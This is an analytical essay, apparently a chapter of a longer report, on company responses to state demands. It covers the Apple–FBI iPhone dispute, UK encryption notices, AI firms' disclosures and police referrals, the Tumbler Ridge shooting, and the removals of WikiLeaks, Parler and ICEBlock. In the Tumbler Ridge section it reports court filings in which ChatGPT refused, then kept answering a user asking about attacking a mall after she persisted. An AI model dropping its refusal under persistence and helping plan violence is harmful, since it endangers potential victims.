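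The iPhone encrypted its contents with a key that depended on the passcode. A four-digit passcode has only 10,000 possibilities, and the phone's hardware took about 80 milliseconds to check each one, so a computer could have tried them all in under 15 minutes. Apple's software prevented this by imposing longer and longer delays after wrong guesses, and it could erase the data after ten wrong guesses. On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to supply software that would remove both protections and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. The FBI could not write this software itself because iPhones run only operating software that carries Apple's digital signature.

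The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". In 1977 the Supreme Court had used it to uphold an order that made a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how heavy the burden was and whether investigators needed the help. Prosecutors argued that Apple met every part of this test. It had made the phone and still controlled its software, the work was small for a company of its size, and nobody else could do it. They said Apple could keep the new software on its own premises, restrict it to this one phone and destroy it afterwards. They also pointed out that Apple had helped investigators get into at least 70 phones since 2008, and argued that it was now refusing in order to protect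 its marketing.

Apple answered that no court had ever used the Act to make a company write software that defeated its own security. It estimated that the job would occupy six to ten employees for two to four weeks, but its main objection was that a court that could order this tool could order it again, or order something worse. State and federal prosecutors held hundreds of other locked phones, and the FBI's director, James Comey, conceded that the decision would guide other courts. Apple also argued that judges should not create a duty that Congress had chosen not to impose. Congress had required telephone carriers to make their networks easy to tap, but not companies like Apple. Finally, Apple claimed that code is speech and that the First Amendment barred the government from compelling it.

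The argument from Congress's silence was the strongest of these. On 29 February a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, James Orenstein, accepted a version of it in a drug case and refused to order Apple to unlock another iPhone. His ruling did not bind the California court.

The day before the hearing in California, the government asked for a postponement because an outside party had shown it a possible way in. A week later, on 28 March, it said that it had the data and no longer needed Apple. In 2021 the Washington Post identified the outside party as Azimuth Security, an Australian company. Officials had told the court in good faith that only Apple could help, but the Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2018 that the FBI's technical units had not consulted one another properly before the lawsuit, and that a contractor had already been about 90% of the way to a solution.

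Because Apple refused, it never had to build the tool, and the legal question stayed open. The search of Farook's phone went ahead anyway. That search was lawful, so the abuse Apple claimed to be preventing would have come from possible later uses of the tool.

### Britain's order on encrypted backups

For years Apple held the keys to most of what its customers stored in iCloud, though not the passcodes to their phones. In December 2022 it introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts backups, photos and notes so that only the customer's devices can open them. With the setting on, Apple can provide almost no content in response to a warrant.

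In January 2025 the British government ordered Apple to keep this material accessible. It used a technical capability notice, which under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 obliges a company to maintain the means of complying with warrants. A minister issues the notice, a judicial commissioner must approve it, and the recipient may not reveal that it exists. The Washington Post reported the order in February and said it covered users anywhere in the world.

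On 21 February 2025, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain rather than build a way in, and said that existing users there would eventually have to turn it off. It also challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance. In April the tribunal refused the Home Office's request to keep even the basic facts of the case secret.

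British officials defend such notices by arguing that encryption should not put terrorists and child abusers beyond the reach of a warrant, and that each search still needs separate approval. Critics reply that hostile governments and criminals could discover and exploit a weakness built for British warrants. Britain's allies also objected because the notice could have exposed Americans' data. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But in October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September, limited to British users' backups. Apple said at the time that it still could not offer Advanced Data Protection in Britain.

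Pressure from a foreign government apparently did more to narrow the order than Apple's refusal did. Apple's withdrawal of the feature also gave Britain part of what it wanted, because Apple could still read backups that new British users would otherwise have encrypted, and Britain could obtain them with an ordinary warrant.

### Government requests for AI chats

Like an email provider, a chatbot's operator receives users' words in readable form, since the model must process them to answer, and usually keeps a copy. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) allows disclosure to governments only under valid legal process or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. Anthropic has similar rules.

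Both companies publish counts of government requests. "Account details" in the table means information such as names, email addresses and payment records, for which a subpoena may be enough. Chat content generally requires a search warrant. Numbers in brackets show the requests after which the company disclosed data.

| Company and period | Account details | Chat content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
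| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists a total of 71 requests for the second half of 2024, and the same report for the second half of 2025 lists 309. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 794 for the first half of 2026, but counts only requests received. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* shows much smaller numbers, and Anthropic had reported no requests for the preceding six months. As of July 2026, the latest report on Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* was still the one for late 2025.

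In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of requests for content and 65% of requests for account details. These figures do not show how often it resisted, because a request can also fail when the email address is wrong or the account does not exist. The same caution applies to Anthropic, which supplied data for 7 of 20 requests for account details. OpenAI disclosed data in only one of ten emergency requests, which police can make without a court order, and this is stronger evidence of resistance.

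These totals exclude national security demands, which US law lets companies report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic between 0 and 99 for all of 2024. Because both ranges start at zero, readers cannot tell whether either company has received any Section 702 directives.

### Reports to the police without a request

Companies also send information to the authorities without a government request. US law requires them to report child sexual abuse material when they learn of it, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests it received. The law permits but does not require companies to report threats of violence. The Stored Communications Act, the main US statute on stored messages, lets a provider voluntarily disclose a customer's messages in an emergency involving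 danger of death or serious injury, although lawyers have not settled how far it covers chatbots.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company decides whether to report a user to the police. Automated systems flag suspicious conversations, and trained staff then review them alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. Staff escalate the most serious cases for deeper investigation under "structured criteria", which OpenAI has not published. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police, even if the user has not stated a target, a method or a date.

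Anthropic makes such reports too. In September 2026 police in Florida arrested a woman on a charge of making written threats after she told Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's systems had flagged the messages, and its staff contacted the authorities after reviewing them. She said she had been using Claude as a diary, according to the news site Cybernews.

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) examines what AI companies tell users about proactively disclosing their conversations to the state, which it calls proactive referral. In October 2026 the researchers collected privacy policies, terms of use, safety notices and government request policies from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and analysed 27 documents. They started from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory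 of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting it came from. For example, a doctor may properly share what a patient says with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. The researchers therefore asked what rules already govern breaking confidences in settings like medicine, therapy and email, and derived eight criteria from those rules.

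On their account, a company may make a referral only over serious harm to life or physical safety, based on facts in the conversation and after a person has reviewed it. The harm should normally be imminent and the target identifiable. The company must hand over no more than necessary and publish its criteria in advance. They also recommend that companies keep self-harm cases away from the police and tell users about a referral once the danger has passed. Under the last criterion, the state should separately control the use of a referred conversation to punish its author.

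Three of the researchers independently judged each company on each point. All three agreed on 41 of the 48 judgments and took the majority view on the other seven.

| Company | Grounds for sharing that its documents give | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others in its safety notice; also rights, property and breaches of law in its privacy policy | Trained staff |
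| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its employees or customers | Not stated |
| Meta | Emergencies, fraud, protection of property and several other grounds | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | Not stated |
| xAI | Protection of rights, property and personal safety | Not stated |
| Google | Protection of rights, property and safety | Not stated |

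OpenAI came closest to meeting the criteria, but only if its narrow safety notice overrides its broader privacy policy, and it has not said that it does. If the privacy policy takes precedence, none of the six companies limits referrals to threats to life and safety. No company required an identifiable target, listed the facts that would trigger a report or promised to tell the user afterwards. Five have a general policy of telling users when a government requests their data, so a user may learn of a subpoena but not of a report the company made itself.

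The study covers only what companies publish, and their private rules may be stricter. Its criteria also assume that conversations with an AI should stay private by default. Its comparison with therapy is weaker than its comparison with email in one respect, because a therapist owes the patient a professional duty and an AI company does not. The central finding, that users cannot tell from the documents when a company will report them, does not depend on which comparison is used. Neither OpenAI's transparency page nor Anthropic's hub gives the number of violent threats referred to the police, so outsiders also cannot check whether the companies follow their policies.

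### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. It considered alerting the police but did not, according to The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026).

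OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a 26 February letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system had detected the account and a human had reviewed it, but OpenAI saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. She wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria and would now refer the same account. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police released her name. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police, Michigan Public reported.

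The victims' families, survivors, the school district and the provincial government have filed 41 lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman in California. They allege that two employees who reviewed the account thought it showed a credible threat and recommended contacting Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). In November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the suits, arguing that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games, and that the company had no duty to warn anyone.

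Excerpts from the chats became public in December 2026, when the court unsealed an amended complaint by the husband of one victim. *Unsealed court documents reveal the Tumbler Ridge shooter’s conversations with ChatGPT* (McIntyre, 2026) describes logs from May 2025 in which Van Rootselaar discussed an attack on West Edmonton Mall and asked about its security. ChatGPT at first refused and said it was ending the conversation, but it generated 67 more replies in the same thread when she persisted. Days later she described a plan to attack an office complex in Calgary with a rifle and a van full of explosives. No court has tested the complaint's claims.

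If the excerpts are accurate and the reviewers saw them, the case for a referral in June 2025 is strong. The user had named real places and a means of attack. Calling the police would have taken OpenAI almost no effort, and closing the account did not stop her from opening another. British Columbia's suit asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP", the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The families also invoke a California rule that a psychotherapist must protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens, arguing that ChatGPT served some users as a therapist. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That answers the legal argument but not the moral one, that OpenAI knew something nobody else in a position to act knew.

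The argument against frequent referrals is that they would also affect people who write similar things and never hurt anyone. The families' lawyers allege that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", as quoted in The Standard's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting*. They present this as an admission of callousness, but it also describes a real difficulty.

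Suppose reviewers see 10,000 flagged accounts, ten of which belong to people who will attack someone. If a rule catches nine of the ten and wrongly selects 5% of the others, police receive about 509 names, of which 500 are false alarms. If a looser rule catches all ten but wrongly selects 10% of the others, police receive about 1,009. The looser rule identifies one more attacker and about 500 more people who had written fiction, vented or confided a thought they would never act on. Some would face armed officers at the door, and others might stop confiding in anyone. Cheon and colleagues cite evidence that people read fewer Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects after Snowden's disclosures. If the same happened with chatbots, companies would no longer see messages from some of the people they hoped to find.

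A referral also gives the state private writing without the warrant that police would normally need. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government and generally does not cover a company that searches its own servers for its own reasons. Cheon and colleagues observe that Rozenshtein's surveillance intermediaries screen suspicions the state already has, whereas a company making a referral produces the suspicion itself. In a country where criticising the government is a crime, a company that reported users to any police force that wanted reports would be a channel for abuse. None of the 27 documents stated whether the criteria for referral vary by country.

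Both sides' arguments support a narrow rule published in advance. Cheon and colleagues would allow a report even when the date and target are unknown, if the conversation shows concrete preparations, such as obtaining a weapon, and a human reviewer has confirmed a realistic intent to attack. That exception might have covered Van Rootselaar's account, depending on what the reviewers saw. No one can know whether a tip would have prevented the attack eight months later.

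Ottawa first sought more reports to police without legislation. The Logic reported that ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting and threatened a new law unless it changed its practices. In a letter two days later, O'Leary promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, as the ministers had requested. Solomon then asked Altman to re-examine every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to police, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). The pressure was informal and meant to protect public safety, and OpenAI said it had loosened its criteria months earlier. But the messages were private, and no court was involved in the minister's request.

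In *British Columbia is suing OpenAI*, the lawyer Lee argues that the province should pass a law requiring companies to report credible, specific threats. A statute would at least put the reporting threshold before a legislature, where people who would be harmed by false alarms could object.

OpenAI has been less willing to give Canadian authorities information about its own conduct. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company would not share Van Rootselaar's chat history with the provincial government. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that it has also gone to court against an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents. Companies protect users from the state by insisting on legal process, but here the user was dead and the records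 might have damaged OpenAI, so insisting on it also protected the company.

### Why being unable to read the data is a stronger position

Yahoo had the messages, so the only question in its case was whether the government was entitled to them. When the judges said yes, the company could comply or pay fines. Apple had no readable copy of the contents of Farook's phone, so the government had to ask it to make something new. That required a bolder legal theory and gave Apple a much better argument about burden and precedent.

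Encryption also does not depend on the resolve of whoever runs the company. An executive can give in to a secret order, a fine or the prospect of a contract, as the telephone companies' executives did. A company without the key cannot hand over the data when officials first approach it in private. Officials must have the product changed, and outsiders may notice the change. British users learned that something had happened when Apple withdrew a feature from them. Encryption also protects the data from a dishonest employee, a hacker or a foreign government with its own demands.

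Encryption is a weaker protection than it sounds in some respects. Apple could not read Farook's phone, but it could have written software that made the passcode easy to guess, and it refused. States can order a company to redesign its product, as Britain did, or buy a way in from a security firm, as the FBI did. A company that uses encryption may still hold account details and records of who contacted whom. Encryption also blocks proper warrants, as Rozenshtein objects.

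Most AI companies, like Yahoo, keep customer data that they can be ordered to hand over. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that its users had deleted. OpenAI protested publicly and appealed, but it had to keep storing them until that September. A company that had never kept the chats would have had little to preserve. An AI service can follow Apple's approach by running the model on the user's own device or by processing requests on servers designed to keep no readable copy. Apple announced a server system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024.

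Such a service would have little to give the police, whether they had a warrant, an unlawful demand or a minister's request. Its operator would also have had no conversations to review in June 2025, so it could not have closed Van Rootselaar's account because of what she wrote.

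## WikiLeaks, Parler and ICEBlock: removals under political pressure

Officials sometimes want a company to take something down rather than hand something over. The First Amendment forbids American officials from censoring lawful speech, and courts almost never block a publication in advance. But the amendment does not bind private companies, so a web host can drop a site or an app store can delete an app without a hearing. Officials can therefore get a company to remove something that no judge would have ordered removed, and the public may see only a company enforcing its terms.

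### WikiLeaks and Amazon

On 28 November 2010 WikiLeaks, a site that publishes leaked documents, and several newspapers began releasing about 250,000 American diplomatic cables. Attackers flooded the WikiLeaks site with traffic and knocked it offline. WikiLeaks then moved to Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers. The Harvard blog post *Amazon's Wikileaks takedown* (2010) explained that it did so because few other services could withstand such attacks.

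The US government had poor prospects of stopping WikiLeaks in court, because in 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop The New York Times and The Washington Post from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, called on the government to shut WikiLeaks down anyway, according to PBS's *WikiLeaks Booted by Amazon, But Site Lives On* (2010).

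Lieberman's staff contacted Amazon on Tuesday 30 November to ask for an explanation. On Wednesday morning Amazon told them that it no longer hosted WikiLeaks. In the Senate Homeland Security Committee's statement that day, *Amazon Severs Ties with Wikileaks*, Lieberman said the decision should "set the standard for other companies" and called on any other host to drop WikiLeaks immediately.

Amazon denied that a government inquiry had prompted its decision, in a statement reproduced in Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010). It cited two of its terms of service, which required that customers own or control the rights to their content and that the content not injure anyone. Amazon argued that WikiLeaks could not have carefully redacted 250,000 classified documents to protect the people they named, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon says it dumped WikiLeaks because it put innocent people in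 jeopardy* (2010).

The first reason was weak because American copyright law does not protect documents that federal employees write as part of their jobs. The second was more serious. WikiLeaks had posted only a few hundred cables by then, and more than half of the collection was unclassified, but the rest included the names of people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence. In September 2011 WikiLeaks published the whole set without redactions.

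WikiLeaks replied that Amazon's account "does not accord with the facts on public record", as the news agency AFP reported in *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010). Amazon had a commercial reason to please Washington, since it was advertising the federal government as one of its biggest cloud customers, according to Techdirt's *Just Weeks After Cutting Off Wikileaks, Amazon Brags* (2010). Reitman and Hofmann, of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), thought it impossible to know whether the senator's call had caused the removal. Even without a threat, the inquiry may have led Amazon to look closely at a customer it had not screened. Amazon would then have applied its own rules sincerely, but to a customer a senator had singled out.

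Losing Amazon's hosting had little effect on the WikiLeaks site. After a morning of patchy service, it returned to its Swedish host, Bahnhof, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon boots WikiLeaks from its computers* (2010).

### The payment companies

Losing its payment services hurt WikiLeaks far more. Within a week of Amazon's decision, PayPal, MasterCard and Visa stopped handling its donations, and Bank of America followed later in December. PayPal cited its acceptable-use policy, which barred customers from encouraging illegal activity. A PayPal executive said the company acted after the State Department called WikiLeaks' activities illegal in a letter. PayPal then clarified that the department had sent the letter to WikiLeaks rather than to PayPal.

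No court had convicted WikiLeaks of anything. In January 2011 Representative Peter King asked the Treasury to put it on the US sanctions list, which would have forbidden Americans to do business with it. The Treasury declined because it lacked evidence that WikiLeaks met the legal criteria. The card companies, which needed no such evidence, had already imposed much of the financial effect of sanctions.

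WikiLeaks claimed in October 2011 that the blockade had cost it 95% of its revenue, and it suspended publishing to raise money. In April 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Valitor, Visa's local partner, to reopen the payment channel for donations, because closing it had breached a contract. Getting that order took more than two years, whereas WikiLeaks had replaced Amazon as its host in a day. The card networks were a chokepoint because a few of them carry most online payments, while many firms can host a website.

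### Parler and Amazon

Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump, claimed 15 million accounts and removed posts only after complaints. The law professor Goldman recounts in *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services* that Amazon, Parler's host, warned it several times that users' posts broke the acceptable-use policy, and that Parler did not deny this but said it was working on the problem.

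On 6 January 2021 a mob attacked the US Capitol. Three days later Amazon told Parler it would suspend the company's account the following night. TheBlaze quoted Amazon as citing a "steady increase" in "violent content". Amazon said it had reported 98 posts inciting violence over the previous weeks. Google and Apple also removed Parler's app from their stores.

Parler sued Amazon on 11 January and asked the court to restore its hosting. It alleged conspiracy in restraint of trade, breach of contract and a form of tortious interference, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). Judge Barbara Rothstein denied the request on 21 January. She called Parler's evidence that Amazon had conspired to protect Twitter, another Amazon customer, "dwindlingly slight", SiliconANGLE's *Parler stays offline after judge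 blocks attempt to reinstate it on Amazon* (2021) reported.

Parler argued that the contract required Amazon to give it 30 days to put things right, but the judge read the agreement as letting Amazon immediately suspend a customer that broke its policy. The interference claim failed because Amazon had apparently acted on its contractual rights and not out of an improper motive. The judge also rejected the idea that the public interest favoured making Amazon host "the kind of abusive, violent content at issue in this case", as quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Judge denies Parler's request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services*.

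Parler accused Amazon of political hostility and of favouring a competitor, not of acting for the state. Trump, whose supporters used the site, still headed the executive branch. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had publicly pressed Apple and Google to act against Parler, but she controlled no agency that could compel them, and her posts did not concern Amazon's hosting. Amazon's warnings also predated the attack. People worried about large companies' power over public debate can reasonably object to the suspension, but the evidence does not show an abuse of state power.

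*Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reported that Parler had only a bare-bones page on a Russian-owned service on the day of the ruling. The network returned in mid-February with a smaller American host, about five weeks after the suspension. In March, Parler dropped its federal suit and sued in state court instead. Apple readmitted the app in May, after Parler agreed to moderate more strictly.

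### Apple and ICEBlock

ICEBlock is an iPhone app for reporting sightings of agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Joshua Aaron, a developer in Texas, wrote it in early 2025. Users tap a map to mark where they see agents, and other users within five miles receive an alert. Reports expire after a few hours, and users cannot post photographs or videos. Apple first rejected the app, then approved it in April 2025 after about five weeks of review that involved its lawyers. These details come from the *Amended Complaint* (2026) that EFF and a New York law firm filed for Aaron, so they are one party's account.

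CNN featured the app on 30 June, and downloads soared. The same day, ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, accused CNN of inviting violence against agents, and the Attorney General, Pam Bondi, warned Aaron to "watch out". The next day Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told reporters that her department and the Justice Department were working out whether they could prosecute CNN. Apple left the app in its store for three more months.

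On 24 September a gunman fired on an ICE facility in Dallas and shot detainees. The FBI's director said the man had searched for apps that tracked ICE agents. On 2 October Bondi told Fox News, "We reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app". Apple removed it that day, along with similar apps. More than a million people had signed up for ICEBlock.

Apple told Aaron that, according to information from law enforcement, the app gave locations of officers "that can be used to harm such officers individually or as a group". Aaron replied that the app had not changed since Apple approved it. EFF notes that Apple's guideline covers content "likely" to cause harm, a stricter test than whether someone could use it to cause harm. Apple also kept Waze and its own Maps available, though drivers use both to report police speed traps.

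Officials had a legitimate concern, since an attacker could use a live map of agents to plan an ambush. If Bondi's Justice Department gave Apple new evidence of a specific danger, Apple may have reached its own conclusion. But neither has published any such evidence, and as of March 2026 the department had not released its messages to Apple, despite a freedom of information request and lawsuit.

Apple is a chokepoint for apps in a way that Amazon was not for websites, because American iPhone users have no practical way to install an app except through Apple's store. People who already had ICEBlock could keep it but could not update it or install it on a new phone. Aaron also abandoned an Android version because Google had removed similar apps.

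### Where persuasion becomes coercion

American courts allow officials to criticise a company, give it information and urge it to change its mind, but not to coerce it into suppressing someone else's speech by threatening to use the government's power.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done, and one distributor stopped selling the listed books. The state argued that it had only offered advice, which he was free to ignore. The Court replied that people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution, and held that the scheme was censorship without the safeguards of a trial. The publishers brought the case, although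 the commission had written only to distributors.

*Backpage v. Dart* (2015) concerned the same pressure on payments that WikiLeaks had faced. Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and MasterCard demanding that they stop processing payments for Backpage, a classified advertising site with a large section of sex adverts. His letter referred to the federal money-laundering law, and both companies cut Backpage off within days. Visa denied that it had felt threatened, but the federal appeals court in Chicago gave this little weight because a company would be unlikely to admit that it feared a sheriff. The court ordered Dart to stop coercing the companies. His aim was respectable, since much of the advertising was for prostitution, but he could not pursue it through threats. Federal authorities seized the site in 2018 under a court warrant.

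In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's chief financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. The justices considered her wording and tone, her power over the insurer, whether it had perceived a threat, and whether she had mentioned consequences. In 2025 an appeals court gave Vullo immunity from damages because earlier decisions had not made it clear enough that her conduct was illegal. The *Rosado v. Bondi Complaint* (2026), in a later case about ICE, relies on the Supreme Court's statement in *Vullo* that officials cannot do indirectly what the law bars them from doing directly.

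A senator has less power over a company than a regulator or a sheriff. In 2023 a federal appeals court found that Senator Elizabeth Warren had not coerced Amazon when she wrote to it about a book containing Covid-19 misinformation, partly because one senator cannot impose a penalty alone. By this reasoning, WikiLeaks would probably have lost a suit against Lieberman, even though he chaired a committee that could summon Amazon's executives.

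### Why pressure is hard to prove

To sue officials, a person whose post or app is removed must also show that the officials caused the removal. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to delete posts about Covid-19 and elections. Lower courts had ordered officials to stop. The Supreme Court overturned the order six to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing, or the right to sue. Standing requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably remedy.

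The majority noted that the platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had begun doing so before much of the government's contact with them. Each plaintiff therefore had to connect particular removals to particular officials' pressure on that platform, and show that this was likely to happen again. The majority found that none had done so, though the dissenters thought one plaintiff, a health activist, had shown enough. The Court did not decide whether the officials had acted lawfully.

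This standard is hard to meet because the company and the officials hold the evidence and both have reasons to keep it private. A company that admits it gave in embarrasses itself and offends the officials. The user sees only a notice citing the terms of service. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* obtained thousands of internal emails and still fell short.

The government settled *Missouri v. Biden* in March 2026. According to The Federalist's *With Missouri v. Biden Settled, It's Time for Censorship Reparations* (2026), the agreement restrains three federal bodies for ten years but protects only the plaintiffs and officials of the two states. Kheriaty, one of the plaintiffs, wrote in *Finally! A Win in Missouri v. Biden* that the agreement leaves the government free to speak for itself and stops it only from suppressing others' speech.

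### The lawsuits over ICE apps

Aaron sued Bondi and other officials on 8 December 2025. In *Free Speech, Jawboning, and Aaron v. Bondi*, the legal scholar Calvert (2026) thought such a case inevitable after the two Supreme Court rulings of 2024. The government moved to dismiss it, arguing that Aaron had not separated officials' criticism from Apple's own reasons for removing the app, and that no official had said anything Apple could reasonably take as a threat. Aaron answered that Bondi had publicly claimed credit for the removal and described it as compliance. The two sides finished their written arguments in April 2026, and the docket showed no ruling as of 16 November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*.

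A similar case in Chicago moved faster. Kae Rosado ran a Facebook group called "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland", and Mark Hodges made Eyes Up, an app for sharing videos of ICE operations. Facebook disabled the group and Apple removed the app. In April 2026 Judge Jorge Alonso found that federal officials had probably violated the First Amendment because they had "demanded, rather than requested" the removals (TechYes, *Trump administration violated first amendment ice tracking*). He also found that they had hinted at prosecution (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Rosado v. Bondi*).

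The two sides could not agree on the terms of an injunction, so Judge Alonso modelled his on *Backpage v. Dart*. His *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* told officials to take "no actions, formal or informal" to pressure Facebook over the group. On 13 November he made the injunction permanent at the request of both sides. News Facts Network's *Court Permanently Blocks Trump Administration From Censoring ICE-Tracking Platforms* (2026) notes that, because the parties agreed to it, the order is not a final ruling that the government broke the law.

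The injunction covers only the Facebook group and Eyes Up, and it does not require Facebook or Apple to restore them. Goldman (2026) argues in *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* that the government had in effect already won by sidelining both for many months. Rosado and Hodges also had an advantage that most targets lack, because Bondi had boasted publicly about the removals. If she had been more discreet, they would have been in the same position as the plaintiffs in *Murthy*.

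### What separates the three cases

| | WikiLeaks, 2010 | Parler, 2021 | ICEBlock, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Staff of a Senate committee chairman | No official, on the available evidence | The Attorney General |
| What officials threatened | Nothing explicit | Nothing | Prosecution of the developer and CNN; no known explicit threat to Apple |
| How fast the company acted | About a day after the inquiry | A day after notice, following weeks of warnings | The same day, after three months of inaction |
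| Another supplier | Yes, within a day for hosting; card payments took years | Yes, after about five weeks | None for American iPhones |

Whether a company objected to a customer before officials did is better evidence of political pressure than how quickly it acted. Amazon gave Parler about as little notice as it gave WikiLeaks, but it had a record of complaints about Parler. It had hosted WikiLeaks for only a few days and showed no sign of concern before the committee's staff contacted it. Apple had examined ICEBlock, approved it and kept it through a summer of public attacks, so Bondi's demand is the most likely reason it removed the app.

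An official may not need to spell out a threat. Bondi ran the Justice Department, which prosecutes federal crimes and was suing Apple for monopolising the smartphone market. In May 2025, President Trump had threatened to put a 25% tariff on iPhones made abroad. No public evidence shows that anyone mentioned the lawsuit or the tariff threat when asking Apple to remove ICEBlock, but Apple's executives knew about both.

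### A company's right to refuse customers

Amazon and Apple can argue that nobody is entitled to their services. Techdirt criticised Amazon but conceded that the company could turn away anyone it wished. CSIS's *WikiLeaks and Free Flow of Information on the Internet* defended Amazon's reliance on its terms, on the grounds that customers who dislike them can decline to sign up. The right to refuse also has constitutional support, as the Supreme Court in 2024 treated a platform's choices about which posts to carry as the platform's own expression. Goldman describes restoring Eyes Up or the Facebook group as a matter of editorial prerogative.

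This is a good defence for the company, but it does not excuse an official who forces the removal. The Rhode Island distributor could lawfully have dropped any book he disliked, but the commission still acted unconstitutionally by frightening him into dropping books.

The companies' freedom to deny service also lets them refuse governments. Microsoft used it in 2025 when it cut off services to an Israeli military intelligence unit, and an AI company uses it when it refuses a use that its government wants, even if the government then retaliates. A law requiring every supplier to serve every customer would protect apps like ICEBlock, but it would also take away suppliers' power to check the state.

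Officials can also fairly object that if judges treated every call from the police as coercion, the police could not warn a host about a terrorist manual or a stolen list of informants. A public record of such requests would let the police give these warnings and let the target see who made the request. Apple already publishes counts of the apps it removes for governments. According to EFF, it reported more than 1,700 removals for foreign governments in 2024 and had never reported one for the United States.

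Having another way to reach users would also limit the damage from a removal. European law requires Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in the European Union, although Apple still checks the apps they offer. If Apple removes an app from its own store there, the developer may still be able to reach users through another one.

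## Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200: cutting off a military customer

Companies are also free to turn away military customers. In September 2025 Microsoft stopped providing some services to the Israeli military after journalists reported that an intelligence unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's computers. No court or government had ordered Microsoft to act.

### An archive of phone calls

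Unit 8200 intercepts communications for the Israeli army, much as the NSA does for the United States. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that the unit kept recordings of millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The reporters had interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian had obtained internal Microsoft documents.

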